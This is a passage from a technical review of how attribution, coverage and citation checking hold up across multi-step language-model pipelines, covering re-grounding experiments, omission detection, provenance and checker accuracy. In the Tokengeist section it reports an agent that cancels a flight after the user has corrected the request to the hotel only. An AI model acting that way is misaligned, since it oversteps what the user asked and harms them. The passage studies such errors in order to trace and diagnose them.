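Bu and colleagues tested which stage should see the problem again if only one can, using pipelines that condensed the text only in the handover between the second and third stages. Re-grounding the third stage, which comes after the condensing, beat re-grounding the second on all seven models and both benchmarks. On MATH-500, re-grounding the second stage was worse than no repair on all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points, but on GSM-Hard this happened on only three. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage gained 25.0 points, re-grounding only the third gained 23.5, and re-grounding only the second lost 2.5.

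This fits the logic of entailment, because a handover that condenses the text can again discard what an earlier stage has just recovered. When the condensing handover came first, both later stages came after the loss and helped about equally, although the researchers had predicted that the earlier one would help more.

Bu and colleagues also proposed a more ambitious rule for predicting which stages would lose accuracy after a condensing handover. It predicted a loss for stages that had to output only an expression to compute, but not for stages that could reason their way to one. Before running two new pipelines, they sealed seven predictions. On four of these, the rule disagreed with a simpler rule based only on the handover. The simpler rule did better on three of the four, and the last was void. In one of the new pipelines, the stage that could reason lost more accuracy on all four models.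 With gemma-3-12B, re-grounding that stage alone gained 46.0 points, compared with 9.0 for the stage that could not reason. Bu and colleagues count their rule as refuted and recommend measuring one stage at a time.

### Why this is not a counterexample to the proof

The experiments measured the accuracy of answers. Nobody checked whether the problem entailed the messages between stages, and some messages may have misstated it. Even if every condensed message was correct, a wrong answer would not show that strict local attribution had failed. In the pens example, the problem's only answer is 27, so it doesn't entail 19, and some step must have gone beyond its inputs. A strict checker should reject the step that computed 19, because the list doesn't say how the difference applies.

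*The Decomposition Tax* shows what is lost in condensing, but it only suggests that a locally faithful message can leave out information the next step needs. The model at that step then has to guess or say that it can't answer. A strict check can block the guess, but it can't supply the missing relationship.

The size of the loss may differ for other kinds of text. Both benchmarks are mathematical, and the loss was smaller on a non-mathematical task in all four available comparisons, though these covered only two models. Re-grounding also does not by itself make splitting the task worthwhile. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding every stage recovered a median of 63 percent of the gap. With the main four-stage pipeline, the re-grounded version beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

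An experiment outside mathematics suggests that noticing a gap is also easier than repairing it. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, ran 60 cases based on consumer complaints through decision, audit and escalation stages, all using the model GLM-5.2. With compressed evidence, the share of decision outputs in the correct format rose from 51 to 85 percent, but none counted as successful. Across three kinds of degraded evidence, every readable audit output reported the problem, yet none of the 112 readable escalation outputs recovered from it. These zeros should be read with caution because success required a positive judgment coded from the model's own output, so a stage that correctly reported inadequate evidence may have counted as a failure. Even with intact evidence, only about half of the decisions succeeded.

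### Whether completeness belongs to attribution

Defenders of local attribution can accept all of this and reply that completeness is a separate virtue. Attribution is about whether a text's claims have support, and any short text must leave out most of a long source. Which facts it should keep depends on who will read it and why, and nobody can determine that just by comparing the text with its source.

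Some evaluations measure support and completeness separately. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a contest in which systems answered 105 complex questions in at most 400 words each. To judge completeness, assessors used "nuggets", key pieces of information taken from relevant documents. A separate evaluation compared each sentence with the document it cited.

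Readers expect generated text to include what matters as well as to be supported by its sources, and medical reviewers count a missing fact as an error. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions but only 5 hallucinations. It also cites a study of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, in which 47 percent of summaries had omissions and 42 percent had hallucinations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI systems that write notes from medical consultations, in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors. In these settings, a system that checks only for support may miss most of the errors clinicians flag.

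The defenders are right to define attribution without requiring completeness, because otherwise checking any compression step would also mean judging what its readers need. But a builder who tells users that every step passed should also tell them that the check doesn't cover omissions. Attribution and completeness are harder to separate when an omission misleads. For example, someone who reads only that attacks fell at eleven clinics may assume that nothing went wrong at the twelfth, when the source shows that something did.

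### Measuring coverage

One way to measure coverage is to run the entailment check in reverse. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract a list of facts from reference documents and ask a model whether the output states or entails each one. Recall is the share of listed facts that the output covers, while precision is the share of the output's own claims that have support. Because some facts matter more than others, a model also rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and in the main setting their sum is the fact's weight. Then

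weighted recall = total weight of covered facts ÷ total weight of all listed facts

Suppose the list for S1 and S2 has five facts, with invented weights in parentheses: the trial enrolled 412 adults (1.5), they had moderate asthma (0.5), 96 patients completed a year (2), attacks fell among those 96 (2), and the fall was 30 percent (1.5). The sentence "Attacks fell among some patients in a trial" has perfect precision, but its recall is zero because it is too vague to entail any of the five facts. An exact copy of S2 entails the last three, so its recall is 3/5, or 0.6, and its weighted recall is 5.5/7.5, or about 0.73.

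Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall, though their figures are more mixed. All six models they tested had higher precision than recall on two sets of questions, but three of the six had higher recall on the third set, LongFact.

Any such measure needs a person or model to decide which facts belong on the list. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would carry into the summary. For a new AI-written summary, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and asks a language model which ones the summary fails to cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model did the ranking. Both clinicians agreed on only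 2.8 and 0.7, respectively, so what counts as an important omission is uncertain. The study also didn't measure how many omissions the system missed, and a model trained on past summaries may learn to overlook what their writers habitually left out.

Asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models struggled to identify deleted passages even with the original and the shortened text side by side. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that general models often missed misleading omissions in news previews. Reasoning models caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

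Fox and colleagues compared how well models acting as judges detect omissions in clinical notes with how well they detect added or altered content. They paired each flawed note with a correct version and measured how often the judge gave the flawed one a lower score, counting ties as half. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where random guessing would give 0.5.

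Results improved when the system first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. The percentage of facts covered did little to separate complete notes, which averaged 95.3 percent, from flawed ones, which averaged 92.9 percent, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes that percentage. Flagging a note whenever any critical fact was missing worked better, catching 24.6 percent of notes with omissions and wrongly flagging 2.7 percent of complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to list and check the facts itself caught 36.9 percent, with 6.2 percent false alarms. On real notes from commercial products, both methods caught more, but false alarms rose to 22.4 and 44.2 percent, respectively.

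*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers a fact without asking a model for a verdict. It changes the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the likelihood a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The drop should be larger if the summary covers the fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The best method that only compared texts, an entailment model, scored 0.64. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also changed the likelihoods, and a simpler version of the method scored only 0.59 to 0.62 after correcting for this. This is a serious weakness for chains, because most of their steps reword text.

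A coverage score can't replace an entailment check, because adding a false claim to a text doesn't reduce its coverage. When Fox and colleagues used their pipeline's coverage score to detect added or altered content, it reached only 0.66, below all eight ordinary judges. However, coverage and citation support need not conflict during writing. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that makes its own list of key facts and uses it to guide retrieval and writing. The system beat an earlier one of the same kind on both measures.

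In a chain, a builder could list the important facts in the source once and check every intermediate text against that list. The builder could then find the step that first dropped a fact and re-ground the step after it.

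## Whether the list of cited sources carries through a chain

A text can cover the right facts and be faithful to its sources but still cite the wrong ones. The term "attribution" covers two separate questions: whether the sources support a sentence, and which of them the sentence should cite. The induction proof settles the first question for strict entailment. It does not settle the second, because it guarantees only that the leaves together support the sentence, and some of them may be unnecessary.

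### Sources that support a claim and sources that shaped it

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a claim, while contributive attribution identifies sources that a model used in producing it. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, any document that gives the same figure corroborates the answer, even if the model never processed it. A document contributed if the model would have answered differently without it. The paper applies the contributive definition only to training data, so "without it" means that the model was trained without the document.

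*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the text in a model's prompt. The method removes random sets of sentences from the prompt and records how probable the original response remains each time. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses that model's weights as the sentences' scores. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

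A source can contribute to a claim without supporting it, and vice versa. When a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the sentence contributed to the claim but doesn't support it. When a model remembers a fact from training that the prompt also states, the prompt supports the claim but may not have contributed to it. Removal tests can't always show whether a passage in the prompt contributed, because knowledge stored in the model can mask the passage's effect (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026).

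Wan and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the traces in GenerationPrograms as contributive attribution. A trace records which sentences the system passed to a module, but the module may not have used all of them. The model that planned the program also read the whole document, so a sentence outside the trace may have influenced its choice of S2.

### Citing too much and citing too little

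Suppose that the program compression(fusion(S1, S2)) shortens the fused asthma sentence to this:

"Among the 96 patients who completed a year, attacks fell by 30 percent."

Both steps pass even a strict check. The trace still lists S1 and S2 as leaves, so the system cites both, although nothing from S1 remains in the final text. Over-citation like this can be worse in a longer chain, since a tree with 20 leaves may end in a sentence that needs only one of them.

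Local attribution can't prevent over-citation, because under the weakening rule a list that supports the final sentence still supports it after 19 useless sources are added.

Under-citation is the opposite mistake. Suppose the report also contains a sentence S4, "The trial took place in Norway," which the program never uses. S4 is still in the planning model's input, and the model generates an instruction for the fusion module to mention Norway. The final sentence describes a Norwegian trial but cites only S1 and S2. It is faithful to the report, but a reader who looks up S1 and S2 will find nothing about Norway and may conclude that the detail was made up.

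A strict local check would catch this, because S1 and S2 don't entail the fused sentence. If every step passes a strict check, the leaves entail the final sentence, so the list includes everything needed to support it. Under ordinary support, small gaps remain. A checker may well accept the good asthma sentence on S1 and S2 alone, although strict entailment also requires S3.

### What precision and recall measure

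The usual measures come from ALCE, the benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The function φ(P, s) is 1 if an entailment checker classifies passage P as supporting sentence s, and 0 otherwise. C is everything that s cites, joined into one passage.

- Recall is 1 for a sentence if it has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
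- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that c doesn't support s alone and the other citations support s without it.
- Precision is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

In the over-cited asthma example, S1 and S2 together support the sentence, so recall is 1. S2 supports the sentence by itself, so its precision is 1. S1 doesn't, and the sentence is still supported without it, so its precision is 0 and the average is 1/2. Each additional useless leaf would lower average precision without changing recall.

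Wan and colleagues used this test on ASQA. On LFQA, where the texts were too long for that checker, they followed *LongCite* (2024), in which GPT-4o gives a sentence 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support and labels each citation relevant or irrelevant. GenerationPrograms scored as follows, in percent:

| What the answer cites | ASQA precision | ASQA recall | LFQA precision | LFQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
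| Sentences | 76.8 | 85.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 |
| Sentences, after refinement | 80.6 | 89.3 | 80.1 | 95.2 |
| Whole documents | 85.1 | 91.6 | 99.2 | 91.1 |

On LFQA, nearly all the sentences have support, but GPT-4o judged almost a quarter of the citations irrelevant, as one would expect from a system that cites every leaf. Over-citation almost disappears when the system cites whole documents, probably because an unnecessary cited sentence often comes from a document that the answer needs anyway.

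The ASQA gap is harder to interpret, because under ALCE's rule every citation on an unsupported sentence scores zero. If those sentences carry about as many citations as the others, precision can't be much above 85.3 even with no superfluous citations. The measured 76.8 is 90 percent of that, so perhaps one citation in ten on the supported sentences is superfluous. The ratio is still 90 percent after refinement, which makes sense because refinement rewrites sentences but doesn't shorten their citation lists.

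Fusion, the main operation on LFQA, takes several sentences at a time, so it has more chances than compression to leave one unused. The figures are not broken down by depth of nesting, so we can't tell from them whether over-citation grows along a chain.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the precision test can mark supporting citations as irrelevant. Suppose a sentence needs facts X and Y, and cites one source for X and two for Y. Neither source for Y supports the whole sentence alone, and if either is removed, the remaining two sources still support it. The test therefore marks both as irrelevant. Fusion often merges sentences that overlap, so some of the citations marked irrelevant on ASQA may support their sentences in this way.

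A list of sources can have high recall on ALCE's measure and still omit relevant sources, because the measure checks only whether the cited sources entail the claim. Worledge and colleagues call this measure "coverage" and reserve "attribution recall" for the share of all supporting sources that the list contains. A claim about whether a drug works may need every relevant study, even if one study would be enough to pass the entailment check. When Wan and colleagues used GenerationPrograms to find sources for existing LFQA answers, it found only 37.3 percent of the sentences that people had marked, and 53.4 percent of the sentences it cited were among them.

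### Shortening the list

A builder could remove superfluous citations at the end by testing the leaves one at a time and dropping each one if the remaining leaves still support the sentence. In the asthma example, the system drops S1 because S2 still supports the sentence, then keeps S2 because nothing else does. A list of k leaves needs k checks, and none of them involves the rest of the source. Because the system removes one leaf before testing the next, it would also keep one of the two sources for Y.

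With strict entailment and a perfect checker, every citation that remains after pruning is necessary. Pruning is riskier with ordinary support, because removing a source can also remove evidence against a claim. For example, "Customers could not enter after noon" looks better supported once the sentence about the side entrance is removed. The system should therefore check the claim against the full list of sources before removing any, and keep the full trace so people can investigate errors.

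### Why databases can do this exactly

Databases have a similar problem, since one query can use another query's result. In *Why and Where* (2001), Buneman and Tan described how to compute where a query's results came from. They distinguished "why" provenance, the source data that influenced a result's existence, from "where" provenance, the places the query copied the data from.

Suppose a database contains three rows, all invented:

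- a: Ana attends the Leeds clinic.
- b: Ben attends the Leeds clinic.
- c: The Leeds clinic uses the new inhaler.

An inner query matches patients with inhalers. Its result "Ana, new inhaler" rests on a and c together, written a·c, and "Ben, new inhaler" rests on b·c. An outer query then lists every inhaler that at least one patient uses. "New inhaler" appears for either of two reasons:

a·c + b·c

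The multiplication sign means "together with" and the plus sign means "or". The result survives if someone deletes row a, because b·c remains, but not if someone deletes row c, because both terms need it. *Query By Provenance* (2016) describes why-provenance as a set of sets, with one inner set for each way of deriving the result. Here the inner sets would be {a, c} and {b, c}.

Green and colleagues generalised this in 2007 with provenance semirings, algebraic structures with suitable rules for "+" and "·". Each operation in a query combines its input labels into output labels. According to *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023), the definition is by induction on the structure of the query, much as the proof about trees of text operations is by induction on height. The outer query needs only the labels that the inner query produced, and the final expression is exact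 however deeply the queries nest. Queries that subtract one result from another need additional structure, since a row may appear in the result only because another row is absent. *ProvSQL* (2025), a current system, uses a richer kind of semiring for them.

Text modules lack the fixed rules that make this possible. The definition of a database operation determines which rows each result depends on, whereas a fusion prompt is only an instruction to merge some sentences. A language model can also add a fact from its training data, which a query can't do. The citation list [S1][S2] also doesn't distinguish S1·S2, where the sentence needs both sources, from S1 + S2, where either is enough.

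A system could attach labels to phrases instead of whole sentences. In the fused asthma sentence, the clause about the 412 adults would be labeled S1 and the clause about the 96 patients would be labeled S2. A compression that kept only the second clause would then pass on only S2. But a model would have to assign those labels and could get them wrong.

### Whether the W3C standard treats derivation as transitive

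PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording the history of data and documents. According to the definition quoted on Open Provenance's *WasDerivedFrom* page, one thing derives from another if someone made it by transforming, updating or building on the earlier thing.

PROV does not treat derivation as transitive. In a January email to the working group, Moreau (2013) wrote that the group had reached no consensus on the point and that the constraints document didn't include transitivity for derivation. That document, *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013), became a W3C Recommendation in April. A W3C draft of PROV's formal semantics lists transitivity rules for two other relations, "alternate" and "specialization", but none for derivation.

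An email from the group's discussions helps explain why. In it, Soiland-Reyes (2011) quotes Graham Klyne's proposal to separate "possibly derived from" and "necessarily derived from". "Possibly derived from" would mean only that one thing appears somewhere in another's history, and Klyne expected that relation to be transitive. The over-cited asthma sentence has S1 in its history but doesn't depend on it. The older *Open Provenance Model* did summarise causal dependencies by transitive closure, which links the ends of a chain directly.

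### Tracing a claim back through a conversation

Many systems keep no program from which to identify the leaves. For example, an AI agent that talks to a customer and looks up records produces only a transcript, in which later turns build on earlier ones. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) try to recover the chain from the transcript.

In their example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance "will provide a full refund". Earlier, the agent had decided the customer was eligible, based on their health reason and an insurance entry in a booking record. A method that scores all the earlier turns in a single pass gives the highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance.

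Tokengeist works backwards in repeated passes:

1. An existing attribution method scores each earlier sentence for its influence on the chosen claim. A turn's score is that of its highest-scoring sentence, and the system follows the top three turns.
2. If a turn comes from the user or the system's instructions, the trace stops there.
3. If a turn is the result of a tool, such as a database lookup, the trace moves to the turn in which the agent called the tool.
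4. If the agent wrote the turn, the system repeats the scoring with that whole turn as the text to explain, up to eight links back.

It then prunes the graph, keeping a link only if its score is at least 0.85 times the highest score among the links from the same turn. For example, if the strongest source scores 0.10, a second source must score at least 0.085.

Tang and colleagues tested this on conversations from two collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. Edge F1 combines precision and recall for the links between turns, and source recall is the share of original sources that the trace reaches. These are averages over four small open models, in percent, with the models' attention weights as the scores:

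| Method | ConFETTI, edge F1 | ConFETTI, source recall | TauBench, edge F1 | TauBench, source recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 38.4 | 33.7 | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| Single pass plus the tool rule | 56.7 | 52.0 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Tokengeist | 70.3 | 91.9 | 52.5 | 86.9 |

Repeated scoring improved source recall most on TauBench, where the chains are longer. It also helped when ContextCite supplied the scores, raising edge F1 from 38.1 to 65.8 on ConFETTI and from 17.1 to 48.6 on TauBench. GPT-4.1 generated the TauBench transcripts, so those scores reflect how a different model processes the conversation. Tokengeist also beat the single pass when models traced conversations in which they had written the agent turns.

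Source recall doesn't penalise superfluous sources, and without pruning Tokengeist cites far too many. In a test on ConFETTI, edge F1 was 72.9 when the system followed only the strongest source at each turn. Following three sources without pruning lowered it to 49.0, and adding pruning raised it to 73.6. But pruning can also discard a real source whose score falls just short. This may be one reason edge F1 was lowest for claims with several sources, at about 52, compared with about 70 for claims that depended on a chain of earlier turns.

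Step 4 can reproduce the problem with S1. If an agent's turn discusses both a refund and a seat change, and the claim uses only the part about the refund, Tokengeist still traces the sources of the whole turn. Tang and colleagues considered tracing smaller spans but expected this to produce much larger graphs, with scores that would be harder to compare.

Tokengeist also measures which text influenced a claim, not whether that text supports it. In one conversation, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway. A correct trace of the agent's report leads to the first request, which explains the mistake but doesn't justify it. For erroneous claims like this, Tokengeist raised the F1 score for finding what led to the error from 0.155 to 0.657, but scored only 0.281 for finding the evidence that would have corrected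 it. It also can't find a source for a claim the agent invented outright, because none exists.

Language models also generated the reference graphs for these tests. Three of the researchers reviewed an early set of graphs for 100 claims and accepted 95 percent of them, including some with minor faults. Tang and colleagues caution that agreement with the graphs doesn't show what caused a model to write a claim.

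## How far entailment checkers can be trusted

An entailment checker can pass an output that its inputs don't support, or reject one that they do. The error budgets, repair loops and citation scores described so far all depend on how often it makes each mistake.

### How checkers work

A checker takes a text and a claim and returns a verdict, sometimes with a probability. Some checkers are classifiers trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment or not. Wan and colleagues ran AutoAIS with one such classifier, TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters.

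Grounding models such as MiniCheck have the narrower job of checking a claim against a document. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was trained on 14,000 examples from an existing inference dataset and 21,000 synthetic examples from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.

A builder can also ask a general language model whether the text supports the claim. Seo and colleagues found that putting nine worked examples in the prompt improved nearly every model they tried. With those examples, OpenAI's o1 scored a macro-F1 of 88.7, against 81.2 for MiniCheck. MiniCheck did worst on claims that needed several steps of reasoning.

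In 2026, several companies released very cheap decision models, which pick from a fixed list of answers and attach a probability without writing any text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of checking a thousand claims at about 5 cents with the decision model Jev and $8.93 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cost matters in a chain because the checker has to run after every step. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers warned in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* that checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

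### Accuracy on current benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published average in November 2026 was 79.5, by a decision model called nimble-v4-max. Their own commercial system, which combines three models, also averaged 79.5. Progress has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, at 77.6. In *Verify with Caution*, from early 2025, Godbole and Jia measured 77.4 for a version of MiniCheck, though on the benchmark's validation claims instead of its test claims. Scores also vary widely between datasets. The six leading published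 systems score about 60 on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, and about 90 on REVEAL, which contains steps from models' reasoning.

A single average hides which mistakes a checker makes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six models on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked unsupported content. Two of the models tied almost exactly but made opposite errors. The table sets their results beside those of the other two 2026 studies, in percent:

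| Checker | Tested by | Balanced accuracy | Supported text passed | Unsupported text passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | Liu and colleagues | 82.7 | 71.2 | 5.9 |
| Perplexity Decider | Liu and colleagues | 82.7 | 96.8 | 31.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Do Rosario and Atef | 73.8 | 73.4 | 14.1 |
| Jev | Do Rosario and Atef | 73.3 | 81.8 | 23.2 |
| GauntletScore | Hobbs and Hinson | 79.5 | 81.9 | 22.8 |
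| Unnamed decision model ("Reader A") | Hobbs and Hinson | 77.9 | 89.1 | 33.4 |

(The figures for supported text in the GPT-6 Astra and Jev rows follow from other counts in that study. Their balanced accuracies average over datasets, while the last two columns pool all 495 claims.)

At the same balanced accuracy, Perplexity's model let through five times as much unsupported text as gpt-6-sol did. The last column matters most to a builder who mainly wants to keep unsupported text out, though a strict checker will also reject a lot of supported text.

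The benchmarks may overstate how well checkers work on chains, because checkers often miss unsupported claims that reuse the document's wording. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how much of their wording also appeared in the document. Among the summaries and long answers that copied most, the five checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims. Compression and fusion produce this kind of text. Every word of the bad asthma sentence, "Among 412 adults with moderate asthma, attacks fell by 30 percent", also appears in the fused sentence it came from. Those checkers date from 2024 or earlier, but the weakness persists. On a set of 558 news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson's Reader A caught only 21 of the 57 that were unsupported. Their combined system caught 33, partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time.

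### What a passed check is worth

The share of bad outputs among those a checker passes depends on how many were bad to begin with. Suppose 90 percent of a system's outputs are good, and the checker passes 95 percent of good outputs and 20 percent of bad ones. Of 1,000 outputs, it passes 855 of the 900 good ones and 20 of the 100 bad ones. So 20 of the 875 passed outputs, or about 2.3 percent, are bad. The checker also rejects 45 good outputs along with 80 bad ones.

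The same checker looks very different when the outputs are better or worse:

| Good outputs before checking | Bad outputs among those passed | Good outputs among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 36.0% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 86.1% |

When nearly all outputs are good, most rejections are false alarms, so a builder who investigates each one will mostly find the checker's mistakes.

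If 90 percent of outputs are good, the measured rates in the earlier table imply that between about 1 percent (gpt-6-sol) and 4 percent (Reader A) of passed outputs would be bad. These figures are only a rough guide to single steps. AutoAIS passed 95.5 percent of GenerationPrograms' module outputs on LFQA, whereas a checker that passes 89 percent of good outputs and a smaller share of bad ones could pass at most 89 percent overall. Either short inputs make good steps easier to recognise or AutoAIS is more lenient than the 2026 models.

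A checker's count of failures is also an unreliable estimate of the true number. On one set of dialogue summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by as much as 12.9 percentage points, depending on the system that wrote them. For the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence, the worst underestimate was 29.8 points. Other checkers overestimated. An error budget built on such counts adds up these errors, so a builder needs human labels for some of the system's own outputs to correct them.

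### What resampling does

A repair loop gives a bad output more chances to pass. Suppose a step is so hard that all five new versions are bad. If the checker passes each one with a probability of 20 percent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

So a checker that stops four bad outputs in five will approve a bad version about two times in three.

If the 100 bad outputs among the earlier 1,000 all come from steps like this, retrying the 125 rejected outputs soon produces a passing version of nearly all of the 45 good ones, but also of about 54 of the 80 bad ones. The pass rate rises from 87.5 to 97.4 percent, but 100 outputs are still bad, and bad ones now make up 7.6 percent of those that passed. If the failures had been random, with 90 percent of new versions good, the loop would have left only about 23 bad outputs. Someone who sees only the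 pass rate would think the loop had worked in both cases.

Treating the checker's errors on repeated attempts as independent is pessimistic, because five attempts at the same step often repeat one mistake in similar words, and a checker that rejects the first will probably reject the rest. AutoAIS seems to have been consistent on ASQA, where it accepted a version of only about one in eight failed outputs. If it had passed bad versions at random a fifth of the time, it would have accepted a version of at least two thirds of them. Refinement raised the share of module outputs that passed by less than two percentage points on either dataset, so repeated attempts can't have let many bad outputs pass.

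### Selecting and scoring with the same judge

If the same checker selects and scores the outputs, an output it wrongly accepts counts as an improvement. On ASQA, AutoAIS was used for both, and refinement raised GenerationPrograms' attribution F1 by 4.0 points. On LFQA, AutoAIS selected the new versions but GPT-4o scored the answers, and the gain was 2.7 points. A bad version that AutoAIS wrongly accepted would raise the LFQA score only if GPT-4o misjudged it too, so the LFQA gain is better evidence that refinement works, although it comes from only 45 questions.

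Picking the best of five answers also helped the baseline, ALCE, more on ASQA than on LFQA. Choosing answers by the judge's scores would produce this difference, but LFQA's much longer sources might too.

The LFQA scores have a different overlap, because GPT-4o both wrote and scored the answers. To test whether it favoured its own text, Wan and colleagues had it score answers by Llama 3.3 70B, and GenerationPrograms still beat ALCE by a wide margin. This is good evidence for the overall advantage but weaker evidence for the 2.7 points, since the Llama runs didn't include refinement.

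Wan and colleagues also compared their language-model judge with people. They shuffled 25 attributions the judge had accepted with 25 it had rejected, and asked two native English speakers whether the cited text supported each statement. The judge agreed with the human labels 78.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 50 items, the margin of error is more than ten points either way.

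The sample was half accepted and half rejected, but the judge accepted 93.7 percent of GenerationPrograms' sentences on LFQA. For those sentences, it matters most how often people agreed with an acceptance, which can't be worked out from the combined figure. If people agreed with every acceptance, they must have agreed with about 56 percent of the rejections, and the judge would be too strict. If they agreed with every rejection instead, they would reject about 44 percent of what the judge accepted. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the two extremes would affect the reported scores very differently.

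### Whether a checker's verdicts are transitive

Strict entailment is transitive, but ordinary support sometimes is not, as in the shop example. A checker of ordinary support can therefore give intransitive verdicts without making a mistake, so a test of consistency needs examples in which both links are strict entailments.

Yanaka and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021. They trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on two basic patterns, one for each link of a chain like the one about Jo, and then tested it on combinations of the two. BERT was right every time when both links held, but only 8.9 percent of the time when the first link alone held. People were right on 98.8 percent of items of the second kind. In one of these, the premise is that someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device, and the conclusion is that a boy was playing in the mud.

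BERT didn't strictly violate transitivity, since it accepted the conclusion whenever both links held. But it also wrongly accepted conclusions when the second link was broken, apparently because the first sentence resembled those it had learned to accept. Adding combined examples with only four verbs to the training data raised BERT's score to 100 percent. However, the researchers also got better results when they left out one of the two basic patterns, which suggests that the models had memorised the combinations without learning to chain the links.

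More recent work has found inconsistency in several related tasks:

- *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test in which a model first judges two hypotheses to be equivalent and then compares each with the same premise. Its verdict should stay the same, but the models tested made inconsistent predictions.
- In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), a language model failed to recognise that a statement entails itself in one of 180 cases. It explained that the two sentences were identical and so there was no inference between them.
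- *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models assign to statements obey logical rules. On transitivity, accuracy often fell as models grew larger, in all three families tested. The paper cautions that this doesn't make larger models worse reasoners overall.
- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) looked for cycles in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4o produced them 4.7 percent of the time, Llama-4 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5 15.3 percent. A method in *TrustJudge* (2025) cut such violations by 11 to 37 percentage points without retraining the judge.

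The last two concern preferences, which can form cycles for reasons unrelated to entailment. A 2025 survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, states that language models lack transitivity, but its example is an older question-answering model that agreed that sparrows are birds and that birds have feet, and denied that sparrows have feet. None of these studies tests a 2026 checker on all three links of a chain of generated texts. A builder can reasonably expect some inconsistency from current checkers but can't estimate how much from these results.

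### Errors that checkers share

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Do Rosario and Atef's counts imply that Jev misjudged 100 of their 495 claims and GPT-6 Astra misjudged 107, with 66 in common. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be only about 22 claims. The two models come from different companies and work in different ways, so using a checker from another provider is not enough to make errors independent.

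The risk is probably greater when the same model writes and checks the text. In the religious education example, the paraphrase module turned "when shared in context" into "by providing context". A model that treated the two phrases as equivalent while writing may well do so again while checking, and pass its own mistake. In earlier research that do Rosario and Atef cite, language-model judges favoured text they had generated.

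Agreement between checkers is still useful. When Hobbs and Hinson's first two models both labeled a claim as supported with high confidence, the label was right 98.7 percent of the time, compared with a base rate of 78 percent. But such agreement covered only a fifth of the claims. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, the full system was not significantly more accurate than its strictest model alone (80.0 versus 79.6).

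### When people disagree about support

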